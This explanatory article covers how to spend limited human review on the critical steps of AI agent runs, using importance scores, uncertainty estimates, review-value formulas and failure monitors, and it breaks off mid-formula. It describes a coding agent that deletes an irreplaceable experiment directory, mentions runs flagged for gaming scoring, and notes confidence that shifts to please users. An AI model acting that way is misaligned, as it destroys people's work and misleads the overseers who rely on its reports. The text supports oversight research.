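# Directing limited human oversight to the critical moments in agent episodes

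## Why people cannot check every step

An AI agent is a system that acts step by step towards a goal, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that types commands into a computer. One attempt at a task is called an episode, or usually a run when the agent is a language model. A run can take hundreds of steps, sometimes thousands, and the people responsible for the agent have time to check only a few. Researchers have therefore looked for a score, computed while the agent works, that would show reviewers which steps are most useful to check.

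*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to build a software project. Partway through, the disk filled up. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find, and the run went on to pass its test. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. Each step looked reasonable at the time, including the deletion, since clearing space is a normal response to a full disk. A reviewer could have prevented the loss by stopping that one command, and could safely have ignored the rest.

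Even steps that are plainly wrong mostly do not matter. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the wrong steps in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, between seven and eight per run, and picked out one critical error in each run, the earliest step at which a correct action, with everything after it going well, would have turned the failure into a success. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 errors. Another 22 stayed in place and did no harm (in one run the agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count). The remaining 104 lasted to the end. Each run has only one critical error partly by definition, because only one step can be the earliest, so the repairs are better evidence that most errors do not matter. A reviewer who stopped the agent at every mistake would spend most of the time on errors the agent would have fixed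 anyway.

### What a choice is worth

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from rewards. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent moves a paddle up or down to return a ball. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the ball and paddle and the ball's direction. An action is a move the agent can make in that state, and the policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. The reward is the number the agent tries to collect, such as +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. A Q-value is the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state.

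Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, use Pong to show that some decisions matter much more than others. While the ball is far away, the agent can move the wrong way and still have time to get back. When the ball is almost at the paddle, a wrong move loses the point. In an invented example where an episode is a single point, moving up might have a Q-value of 0.60 and moving down 0.58 while the ball is far away. When the ball is close, moving up is still worth 0.60, but moving down is worth −1 because it loses the point. The difference between the best and worst action grows from 0.02 to 1.60.

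Scores for choosing what to review fall into three overlapping families. An importance score is any number meant to measure how much the choice of action matters at a step. The value gap, one measure of importance, is the difference in Q-value between the actions available in the same state, such as the 1.60 just worked out. Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is about its next action, which one can estimate from its probabilities, its stated confidence, or disagreement between several models.

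The steps that matter most can be quite different from the steps where the agent is least certain. When the ball is far away, the agent may be evenly split between up and down, but the choice doesn't matter. When the ball is close, the value gap is large, but a well-trained agent may get the move right nearly every time, so a person called in to watch would mostly see correct moves. In the case of the full disk, uncertainty may not have helped at all, because an agent that doesn't know a directory is irreplaceable has no reason to hesitate before deleting it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that some uncertainty lies in the tools and the environment and can't be found by looking inside the model.

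Grushin and colleagues also propose a standard for judging such scores, called true criticality. It is the drop in expected reward when random actions replace the agent's own for a few steps. Researchers measure it by running the episode forward many times from the same point. This is possible in a game but generally far too slow for live use, so the quick scores stand in for it.

### How long the tasks have become

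METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and put it at about 50 minutes for the best models at the time, doubling roughly every seven months. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This is roughly a thirtyfold increase in twenty months, though the different task sets make the comparison inexact.

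The exact horizons are somewhat uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour horizon were too high by that factor, the corrected horizon would still be nearly 12 hours, which is longer than a working day.

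METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works alone for 27 hours. A reviewer has fewer steps to read than a human colleague would have left, but more happens in each step, and the steps arrive faster.

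The failed runs that Qi and colleagues collected from a set of difficult programming tasks averaged about 120 steps. At one minute a step, checking one such run would take two hours. METR launches around 1,000 runs to evaluate a single model, six on each of its tasks. If those runs were also about 120 steps long, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. METR instead has several people look at runs flagged because the agent may have gamed the scoring. Language models and keyword searches flag some of these runs, and staff flag others by hand.

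A minute per step is also optimistic, because the evidence that a step is wrong often lies far back in the run, for instance in a condition that the user set at the start. The reviewer of step 90 may have to read many of the 89 steps before it. Trained annotators with the whole record in front of them find this hard. When Qi and colleagues asked three people to locate the critical error in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the 120-step programming runs it was 0.67. Length may not be the only reason, since code is also harder to read than a conversation with a customer. The review budget, meaning the number of steps or minutes that people can spend checking, runs out sooner than the number of flagged steps would suggest.

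### Before, during and after

People can review an agent's work at three moments, and the same score may be useful at one of them and useless at another.

With approval, the agent stops before acting and waits for a person to say yes or no, as when a coding tool asks permission to run a command. In the full-disk case, only approval could have saved the experiment. But approval requires a person to be available, and the work stops until that person answers.

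An alert brings a person in while the agent is still running. Grushin and colleagues envisage a team that supervises several drones or self-driving trucks at once and turns to whichever one has reached a point where a wrong action would have serious consequences. The agent may not be able to wait, since a car on a motorway keeps moving while its driver looks up. A takeover happens when a human driver or operator takes control from an automated vehicle, on request or unprompted. That person must first work out what is going on.

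Inspecting a run after it ends cannot prevent its failures, but it can help people find the fault, undo whatever is reversible, and improve the next version of the agent. Grushin and colleagues give the example of an analyst trying to learn why a shipment arrived 20 hours late after a string of detours. The record may hold thousands or even millions of steps, and a good score would help the analyst find the few that caused the delay.

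The information available to the score also differs between approval and inspection. At approval, it can use the history so far and the agent's proposed action, while at inspection it can use the whole run, including how it ended. A method that identifies the bad step from a finished run may be excellent for debugging but useless for prevention. Lin and colleagues raise this objection to confidence scores that a model gives at its last step, which come too late for anyone to act on. They want a reliability estimate that is available during the run.

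### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A rising score might mean that the run will probably fail, and it might also mean that a review at this step would help. These are separate questions, and whether the person who answers the alert can improve the result is a third. Much of the confusion about critical moments comes from treating evidence about one of these questions as evidence about another.

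In Pong, once the ball has passed the paddle the point is certainly lost. A predictor of failure should be at its maximum, and the value of a review is zero, because every remaining action leads to the same result. The full disk is the reverse case. That run passed, so a perfect predictor of test results would have given it a clean bill, and yet it contained a step at which a review would have been worth weeks of computing. (Part of the trouble there is that the test did not measure the harm. A score trained to predict passes and failures inherits whatever the test leaves out.)

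Whether a review would help at a given step depends on the difference between how the run would turn out if the agent carried on and how it would turn out if something changed at that step. Lin and colleagues call this difference the intervention advantage and argue that it matters more during a run than the chance of failure. It is also much harder to observe, since any real run has only one outcome. Labels made by hand are a partial substitute. Rahman and colleagues mark the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available at that point, but an agent can make such a mistake and still solve the task. The critical error that Qi and colleagues mark is closer to what a reviewer wants. However, their definition assumes that everything goes right after the correction, and a real agent may well go wrong again. The label therefore gives roughly the most that a correction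 at that step could achieve.

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it sees the problem, knows a better action and carries it out in time. A reviewer who was asked to approve the deletion without knowing what the directory held might well have approved it. Here, an intervention is any change that a person or software makes to a run in progress. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing runs, or wrong actions, that an intervention corrects. The disruption rate, d, is the share of sound runs, or right actions, that an intervention spoils. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who rejects every proposed action will block all the bad ones but also prevent the agent from finishing anything.

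### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A score can flag a step that needed no review (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that did (a miss). Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but adds false alarms. Misses are harder to count because somebody has to find out what was at stake at the steps that were not flagged. Grushin and colleagues observe that earlier tests of importance scores concentrated on false alarms and tended to ignore misses, because the researchers had no independent measure of which steps mattered.

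Studies of failure prediction usually report a single number, the AUROC. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A reviewer who checks only runs scoring above 0.55 sees two of the failures, misses the third and gets no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.25, the reviewer sees all three failures and one successful run.

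The AUROC does not account for how rare failures are, which matters a great deal when the review budget is small. If five steps in a 1,000-step run need review, a score that catches four of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 54 flags. About 50 of those would be false, so the reviewer would find a problem in about one flag out of thirteen. An AUROC computed over whole runs also measures only how well a score predicts whether a run will fail, not how well it identifies which step to review.

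### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical analysis can identify the best rule for allocating a limited number of reviews, but the result is only as good as its assumptions about the effort reviews take, the harm errors cause and how often errors occur. Games come closest to measuring cleanly where a review would help, because a researcher can save the position, try another action and compare the scores. But researchers can learn little about people from games unless people take part. In experiments with robots and learning agents that ask for help, a real person can answer the requests, and researchers can measure how much a given number of requests helps.

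Recorded runs are the easiest data to obtain for studying language-model agents. They work well for studying whether a run will fail, because researchers can compute a score at each step and compare it with the known outcome. But they can't show what would have happened if a step had gone differently. To find out, researchers have to restore the agent and its computer to a point partway through a run, change something, and let the run continue. This gives direct estimates of r and d. If software makes the change, the estimates apply to software, and a human reviewer may do better or worse.

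Researchers can test how people respond to alerts most directly in driving simulators. They decide when the car asks for help and record what the driver does, but every driver knows that no one will get hurt. Records from real roads involve real danger, but researchers can't tell from them what would have happened otherwise, and a list of takeovers omits the times when a driver should have taken over and didn't. Data on how people review software agents come from ordinary work, with its deadlines and distractions. Researchers can use these data to measure how often people approve, interrupt or look away, but need further evidence to judge whether they were right to do so.

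## How a decision can be scored for review

The simplest importance score is the value gap, the best Q-value minus the worst. For a state s and the actions a available in it,

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The 0.02 and 1.60 in the Pong example come from this calculation. Torrey and Taylor (2013) used it in *Teaching on a Budget* to ration the advice one program gives another. A teacher program that has mastered a game watches a student program learn it, and can tell the student what to do only a fixed number of times. The teacher gives advice whenever I(s) reaches a threshold, until it has used up its allotted advice.

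I(s) can be large because of one terrible option that no sensible agent would take. The score that Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used is less sensitive to a single bad option, because it compares the best action with the average:

C(s) = max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions

C(s) is what the agent would lose, on average, by choosing one action at random instead of choosing well. In their example, a car on an empty highway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side with little effect. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, almost every action except slowing down is bad, so C(s) is large. Grushin and colleagues' true criticality extends the idea to several random actions in a row.

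Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, started from the return, which is the total reward the agent ends up with. Returns vary partly through luck and partly because different actions lead to different results. If one subtracts the variance that would remain once the agent had fixed its action, what is left is the variance due to the choice, and this equals the variance of the Q-values:

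SI(s) = variance of Q(s, a) across actions

They gave every action equal weight and flagged the 10% of states with the highest scores, so that the agent could experiment less in those states and train faster. In a maze where a line of cliffs had a single gap, the gap scored highest. A top-10% rule suits a fixed review budget, but it flags a tenth of the states even when nothing in the episode can go badly wrong.

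These formulas can rank the importance of two states differently. Suppose a car on a straight, empty road has ten possible actions. Nine are harmless and worth 0, and the tenth, a hard turn into a wall, is worth −10. At a junction, five actions are worth 0 and the other five are worth −6.

| Score | Straight road | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 6 |
| Best minus average | 1 | 3 |
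| Variance | 9 | 9 |

The straight road is a version of an example from Spielberg and Azaria's *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They point out that the variance there may be low because most actions are harmless, even though one turn of the wheel would be disastrous. As a possible remedy, they suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. The score then depends on how likely the agent is to make the mistake. If the driver turns into the wall one time in a thousand, the weighted variance is about 0.1, far below the unweighted 9. If the driver turns into it three times in ten, the weighted variance is 21. The weighting therefore makes the danger harder to see when the driver is competent, but that may be what a reviewer wants, since there is little point in watching for a mistake that the agent almost never makes.

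The 2024 paper *Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality* stays closer to the original gap by subtracting the worst reward after one wrong step from the reward expected under the agent's policy. If the policy always picks the best action, the result equals I(s).

### Two readings of the same gap

Torrey and Taylor credit the value gap to Clouse (1996), who used it in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* to estimate how confident a learner was. On that reading, a small gap means that the learner sees little difference between its options, so it is unsure and should ask for help. Torrey and Taylor instead used the gap to measure importance. They took a small gap to mean that the choice hardly matters, so the teacher should save its advice for later.

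Both readings are reasonable, because the Q-values come from different programs. Clouse's came from a learner that was still learning, and Torrey and Taylor's from a teacher that had finished. Suppose a beginner at Pong values every action at 0. Its gap is zero everywhere, even when the ball is about to pass the paddle and the teacher's gap would be 1.60. If the beginner asks for help whenever its gap is small, it will ask all the time, which is a reasonable policy for a beginner. If a small gap is instead taken to mean that the state is unimportant, the beginner will get no help.

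A small gap in Q-values can mean either that the actions are about equally good or that the agent has not learned the difference, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which. A trained agent in an unfamiliar situation has much the same problem as a beginner. Using a better program's Q-values avoids this problem, but anyone who has a better program could give it the task instead.

In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) object that earlier advice rules assume the teacher constantly monitors the student to know when to step in, which is tiring for a human. If a person has to watch every step to compute the importance score, the score saves none of that person's attention.

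The same reversal happens with policy entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a,

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy H is zero when the agent always picks the same action, and highest when it is equally likely to pick any action. An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain would ask when H is high. Huang and colleagues instead counted a state as critical when H was low.

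Their reading works because they trained the policy with a bonus for acting randomly, which encouraged it to settle on one action only where the choice affected its reward. Without the bonus, a policy can become almost deterministic everywhere, making every state look critical. Even with the bonus, they found the Q-value version more reliable, because a policy can collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of its environment. For example, if the environment caps steering commands at a maximum, a policy can vary its commands widely above that maximum without changing what the car does.

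### Criticality as people judge it

People can supply the score. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Spielberg and Azaria propose a number between 0 and 1 that a human trainer, or a rule of thumb, assigns to each state. They compare the trainer to a driving instructor who tells a student to watch out for an obstacle but doesn't say whether to brake or steer. Formally, the number should be proportional to the variance of the Q-values under the best possible policy. Their later paper on varying step numbers drops that condition, since people often don't know the best policy. For Pong, a simple rule could assign 0 when the ball is moving away from the agent and 1 when it is approaching.

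*The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) scores the potential harm of the proposed action instead of the criticality of the state. The agent asks for permission when the score exceeds a threshold. This works better for deciding when to require approval, because a critical state may need no review if the agent is about to do something harmless.

They accept false alarms to keep the model simple. Adding detergent to a salad should score high, but they also accept a high score for adding detergent to laundry, because the model may recognise only that detergent is dangerous. Their other example is an instruction to send a secret military report to "B.M.", who might be a colleague or an enemy agent. The action should count as critical because it isn't clear from the words alone which one B.M. is.

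Some harmful actions contain no warning sign. "Put the baby on the balcony!" has neither a dangerous verb nor a dangerous object, but it could be fatal in freezing weather. One proposal is for the owner to list people and objects so valuable that the agent must always ask before doing anything with them. Such a list would have saved the experiment on the full disk if it had included the directory.

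To set the threshold, several people vote on which actions in a sample should require permission. The designer then picks the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of those actions. This limits misses in the sample but not false alarms. If the model gives low scores to some actions that need permission, the designer has to lower the threshold, and the operator will receive requests about many harmless actions.

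### What a review is worth

Whether a step deserves a review depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and what the reviewer would do. Let q be the chance that the proposed action is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability r, the recovery rate, and avoids a loss L. If it is right, the reviewer spoils it with probability d, the disruption rate, and causes harm h. In both cases the review takes time valued at c.

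On average, then, a review gains q·r·L by correcting wrong actions and loses (1 − q)·d·h by spoiling right ones. The value of the review is

V = q·r·L − (1 − q)·d·h − c

This score is the intervention advantage for a single action, minus the reviewer's time. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Calibration Is Not Control* as Q(intervene) − Q(continue), where each Q is the expected utility of the whole run after that choice. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* that the balance of r and d can determine whether an intervention helps or hurts.

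This example uses a fairly good reviewer, with r = 0.8 and d = 0.05, and sets h = 2 and c = 0.5. It has four invented steps. In the first, the agent chooses how to format a report. In the second, it deletes some files, a task it almost always gets right. In the third, it pays one of two suppliers with similar names. In the fourth, it overwrites a file that it believes has a backup. It estimates the chance of error in this last step at 0.01, but the true chance is 0.4.

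| Step | Chance of error, q | Loss avoided, L | Value of review, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting choice | 0.5 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Deletion | 0.001 | 100 | −0.52 |
| Payment to an ambiguous recipient | 0.3 | 20 | 4.23 |
| Confident mistake | 0.4 (agent's estimate: 0.01) | 30 | 9.04 (by the agent's estimate: −0.36) |

For the payment, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8. Subtracting 0.07 for the risk that the reviewer spoils a correct payment and 0.5 for the reviewer's time leaves 4.23.

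A reviewer with time for only one check would choose a different step under each score. Ranking by uncertainty puts the formatting choice first because the agent is evenly split, but a mistake there would do too little harm to justify the reviewer's time. Ranking by importance puts the deletion first, where the reviewer would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Multiplying the agent's own estimate of q by L gives 0.5, 0.1, 6 and 0.3, which puts the payment first. The payment is a good choice, but the overwrite is the best one, even though the agent's own estimate implies that it isn't worth checking.

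The formula also gives a break-even point. A review is worth its cost when

q > (c + d·h) / (r·L + d·h)

With these numbers, reviewing the formatting is worthwhile only if the agent gets it wrong more than 67% of the time. For the deletion, an error rate of about 1 in 134 would be enough, but the actual rate is 1 in 1,000. If the files were worth 750 instead of 100, reviewing the deletion would be worthwhile even at that rate. The stakes must therefore be very high to justify reviewing an agent that is almost always right.

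The product of uncertainty and importance is a better score than either alone, but it doesn't account for how likely the reviewer is to correct a mistake. If the reviewer could correct fewer than about one in ten wrong payments, checking the payment would cost more than it saved. This could easily happen if the reviewer doesn't know which supplier the customer meant. The value gap also only approximates L, because the mistake the agent is about to make may not be the worst one available.

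Torrey and Taylor dealt with q more directly. They noticed that a teacher wastes advice when the student was going to act correctly anyway. In a variant called mistake correcting, the student announces its action in advance, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action differs from its own choice. The teacher then knows whether the action is wrong, at least by its own standards. They also tried predicting the student's action from its past behaviour. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the predictions were right only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three actions.

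### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

The confident mistake is hard to fix by adjusting the agent's confidence. A common correction, recalibration, rescales stated confidence to match observed accuracy. If the agent gives the overwrite and a hundred safe steps the same 0.01 chance of error, recalibration would move all 101 estimates by the same amount, and the overwrite would still be indistinguishable from the safe steps.

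Zhang and colleagues argue that rescaling a score changes its values but not the order in which it ranks the steps, so people who can choose the threshold freely can make the same decisions with the old score as with the new one. In the household tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, recalibration cut the average error in one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions based on the score.

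An error in the agent's Q-values can likewise make the importance score too low. If the agent doesn't know that a directory is irreplaceable, it will put a low value on keeping it, and the gap between deleting and keeping will look small. Uncertainty and importance are then both too low, and multiplying them doesn't help.

Finding these steps takes information from outside the agent, such as a second model, a fixed rule about certain actions, or a person's knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people which states a robot treats as critical before they start using it. A passenger might see that a self-driving car treats red lights and marked crossings as critical, but not pedestrians who cross elsewhere, and would then know to watch for that situation and take control. The moments to worry about are those that the person considers critical and the robot doesn't. These aren't on the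 robot's list, so somebody has to notice that they are missing.

### Hopeless states and reversible mistakes

In a hopeless state, like Pong once the ball has passed the paddle, L is zero because no action can help. The value gap handles this case correctly because it is close to zero when all the actions are equally bad. It also handles states that are safe whatever the agent does. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, Karino and colleagues found that one frame in which the paddle was already certain to meet the ball did not count as critical. However, an agent that asks for help whenever its gap is small may ask in both hopeless and safe states.

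Zhang and colleagues found that hopeless states are common among the ones that look riskiest. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where a language model does chores through text commands, and tried several continuations from the same point. At points where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. The two kinds of points were mixed throughout the risk scale, so raising the threshold would not have separated them. Stopping a hopeless run is still useful because it avoids the remaining steps, but it doesn't require an expert.

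The value gap measures what is at stake in the agent's next action, and it can badly understate the benefit of handing over everything that follows. A Q-value normally estimates how well the task will go if the agent itself carries out the rest of it. If a robot can't thread a needle, every way of picking up the thread will have a low value and the gap between them will be small, even though a person who took over could still finish the job. Scoring a handover requires the comparison that Zhang and colleagues make between the run with the intervention and the run without it.

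L is also lower when a mistake can be reversed. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may be impossible to undo. Two runs with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easily the agent could recover.

The loss that a review avoids is therefore measured against what would have happened without it, including any repair the agent would have made itself. Suppose the payment in the earlier example goes into a queue, and the agent cancels nine out of ten wrong payments at a cost of 1 each. The tenth still costs 20. The average loss from a wrong payment is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, and the value of a review falls from 4.23 to about 0.13. Since Qi and colleagues found that agents repaired most of their non-critical errors, ignoring repairs could greatly overstate how many steps need checking.

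Accurate Q-values account for an agent's ability to correct a mistake later, because they count all future reward. Other scores may leave this out. Karino and colleagues criticise methods that look for bottlenecks, the places an agent has to pass through, because an agent that makes a wrong move there may be able to turn back and lose very little. A person's rating of potential harm can have the same flaw if it reflects how alarming an action sounds rather than how easily the agent could undo it.

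An action can also become harder to reverse over time. A mistaken payment is easy to cancel while it is in the queue but hard to recover once the money has left. Waiting may give the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but as Lin and colleagues point out, help is most valuable before the agent commits to something irreversible.

### Estimating error in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no Q-values, and it can write any command rather than choosing from a short list of moves. Researchers have mostly used estimates of its uncertainty in place of q.

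Some estimates use token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Low probabilities for the tokens it chose suggest that the model was uncertain. This method needs only one run of the model, but it requires access to the probabilities, and many commercial services provide only the text. The probabilities also depend on wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, so a model can be uncertain about the phrasing but quite certain about the meaning. The probability of a whole output also falls as the output gets longer, so a score can partly measure length.

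The model can also assess itself. It can state its confidence along with each action, or it can judge whether its own proposed answer is true, with the probability it gives to the word "True" serving as the score. Stated confidence takes little extra compute and works with any model. However, models tend to give high, round numbers, and the training that makes them better assistants can make the problem worse. Lin and colleagues also note that stated confidence can shift to match what the other party seems to want. Actions are a further difficulty because, to know whether a command will work, the model has to predict how the computer will respond, and it may have no good basis for doing so.

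Measuring sampled disagreement takes more computing because the model has to answer the same question several times. The spread of its answers indicates how unsure it is. Researchers group answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy, so that differences in wording are not counted, and call the result semantic entropy. For example, if an agent proposes ten differently worded commands, of which six delete one directory and four delete another, the entropy is 3.3 bits when each command counts as a different answer and 0.97 bits when they are grouped into two actions. The lower figure better describes the agent's doubt.

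Grouping is harder for actions than for sentences. Two different database queries can return the same result, and the same command can have different effects if the files have changed between runs. Sampling also misses mistakes the model makes consistently. If all ten sampled commands delete the directory that holds the only copy of an experiment, the disagreement is zero.

The cause of the uncertainty also matters because it affects who can help. When a request is ambiguous, as with the two suppliers, the agent should ask the person who made it. When the agent lacks a fact, it may do better to look it up, since asking a user who doesn't know it either would waste their time. In the formula, r depends on whether the question goes to someone who can answer it. Lin and colleagues note that a single uncertainty score can't distinguish these cases.

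None of these methods estimates L. If an agent is equally unsure about a heading and a bank transfer, both get the same uncertainty score. The stakes have to come from another source, such as a person's rating or a list of risky commands. A closer substitute for Q-values is to let the agent continue many times from an intermediate point and count how often it succeeds. Researchers have used this to label steps in mathematical reasoning, where it's easy to go back and try again. It is much less practical when a step can't be undone, such as sending an email.

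### Why uncertainty builds up over steps

Even a small chance of error per step becomes large over a long run. Let λ be the chance that a step fails, given that every earlier step succeeded. If λ stays the same throughout and no failure can be repaired, the chance that a run of T steps succeeds is

R = (1 − λ)^T

With λ = 0.01, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Agents repair many of their mistakes, so λ should count only the errors that would eventually make the run fail. Counting every mistake would make R far too low.

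Multiplying the agent's confidence at each step can give a poor estimate of R, because small errors in confidence compound. If the agent's confidence is 99% at each step but the actual chance of success is 98%, the product over 100 steps is 37%, while the real chance of completing all of them is 13%.

The product of the step confidences can be wrong even when the confidence at every step is right on average. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time, where multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the real chance is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. In agents, successes tend to go together, because a run that has started well is likely to continue well. In Lin and colleagues' measurements on ALFWorld, multiplying the steps' average success rates gave too low an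 estimate for anything longer than a few steps. Overconfidence makes the product too high and this dependence makes it too low, so both the size and the direction of the error can differ between tasks.

A bigger problem for a reviewer is that the accumulated risk doesn't show which step to look at. It tends to rise as the run gets longer, so a fixed threshold will often trigger late, perhaps long after the step that caused the trouble. The agent may also have become more confident by then. If it misreads a file at step 5 and bases later decisions on that misreading, its uncertainty at step 90 can be low because it is reasoning well from a false premise.

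SAUP, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues review, weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation to account for stakes, so doubt at a critical step counts for more. This is close to multiplying uncertainty by importance, and it has the same weakness when the agent is wrongly confident.

Lin and colleagues recommend re-estimating λ at each step from the history so far. But few recorded runs reach the later steps without a failure, and that is where the estimate is most useful. If 1% of the surviving runs fail at each step, only about 370 of 1,000 recorded runs survive to step 100, and about 50 to step 300.

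## Rules for spending a limited review budget

Once a run is over, a reviewer can simply rank all the steps by score and read from the top until the budget runs out. During a run, a reviewer at step 40 doesn't know whether step 150 will score higher, and by step 150 it may be too late to undo what the agent did at step 40. Reviewers therefore have to set a threshold in advance and check each step whose score exceeds it.

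A fixed threshold can use up the review budget too early or leave it unspent. Suppose a reviewer has time for five checks per run and sets a threshold that an average run exceeds at five steps. A troubled run may use all five checks by step 30, leaving none for an irreversible command at step 180, while a quiet run may use none. Torrey and Taylor's teacher program could run out of advice early in the same way. One remedy is to raise the threshold when few checks remain and lower it when many do. Another is to share one budget among many runs, since the number of flags in a thousand runs is usually easier to predict than the number in one.

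If more steps have a positive value of review, V, than people can check, the formula sets the value of reviewer time, c, too low. Raising c until the expected number of reviews fits the budget gives a threshold that directs reviewers to the steps where they help most, provided the estimates of V are right.

### Why rare errors produce so many false alarms

Suppose 1,000 runs of 200 steps contain 100 decisive errors among their 200,000 steps. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other steps will find 80 errors and raise 9,995 false alarms, so only 0.8% of its 10,075 flags mark decisive errors.

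Reviewers who check 2,000 randomly chosen flags will see about 16 of the errors, whereas 2,000 steps chosen at random from all steps would turn up one. To check every flag within the budget, they need a detector that still catches 80 errors but has a false-alarm rate below about 1%. Even then, only one flag in 25 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.04%.

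Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of errors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that flag half of all steps.

A second detector can screen the flags before people see them. Suppose it also catches 80% of errors and wrongly passes 5% of the rest, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Then 64 errors and about 500 false alarms remain, and reviewers could check all of them with time left over. But two language models reading the same record may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

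### Setting a threshold from past runs

A detector that checks every step of a run has many chances to raise a false alarm. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per step and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a 200-step run with no problems.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) instead controls the false-alarm rate for the whole run. If higher scores mean more trouble, a run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The method therefore records the highest score from each past successful run and sets the threshold so that few of those scores exceed it.

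The past runs might be unrepresentative by chance, so the method adds a margin. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and an acceptable probability, δ, that the sample turns out to be misleading. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of future successful runs will trigger an alarm. The number n of past successes has to satisfy

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, this requires 59 successful runs. Lowering α to 1% raises the number to 299. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold at infinity, which satisfies the guarantee but means it never raises an alarm.

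The guarantee holds for any score, even a worthless one, because it limits only how often successful runs trigger alarms. It doesn't ensure that the method will catch any failures, and it doesn't identify the step that needs review. A user who cares more about missed failures can calibrate on failed runs to limit the miss rate instead, but this leaves the number of false alarms uncontrolled.

Sadhuka and colleagues replace the raw score with a ratio: the probability of the scores so far in a failing run divided by their probability in a successful one. If the exact ratio were known, the chance of it ever reaching 1/α in a successful run would be at most α, so a threshold of 20 would limit false alarms to 5% without calibration. In practice, they estimate the ratio from a few hundred past runs and still calibrate the threshold. Across six datasets and three agents, this caught more failures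 than a threshold on the raw score. On one dataset, stopping runs that were predicted to fail preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### Learn then Bet

*E-valuator* needs an existing score. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns one from past runs and designs it for the rule that will use it. It labels each complete run by whether it needed intervention, which in the paper's experiment means whether the run failed.

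The method starts from a pool of 5,356 yes-or-no conditions that a computer can check during a run, such as whether three tool calls in a row have failed. A language model helped propose the conditions, and the count includes variations and negations. A search program combines conditions into rules, and the resulting monitor fires at any step where at least one rule holds. The search looks for a monitor that fires on a small share of the steps in successful runs and a large share in failing ones.

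The method then bets on failure. It starts with an evidence score of E = 1 and updates it at each step:

E(t) = E(t − 1) × exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ))

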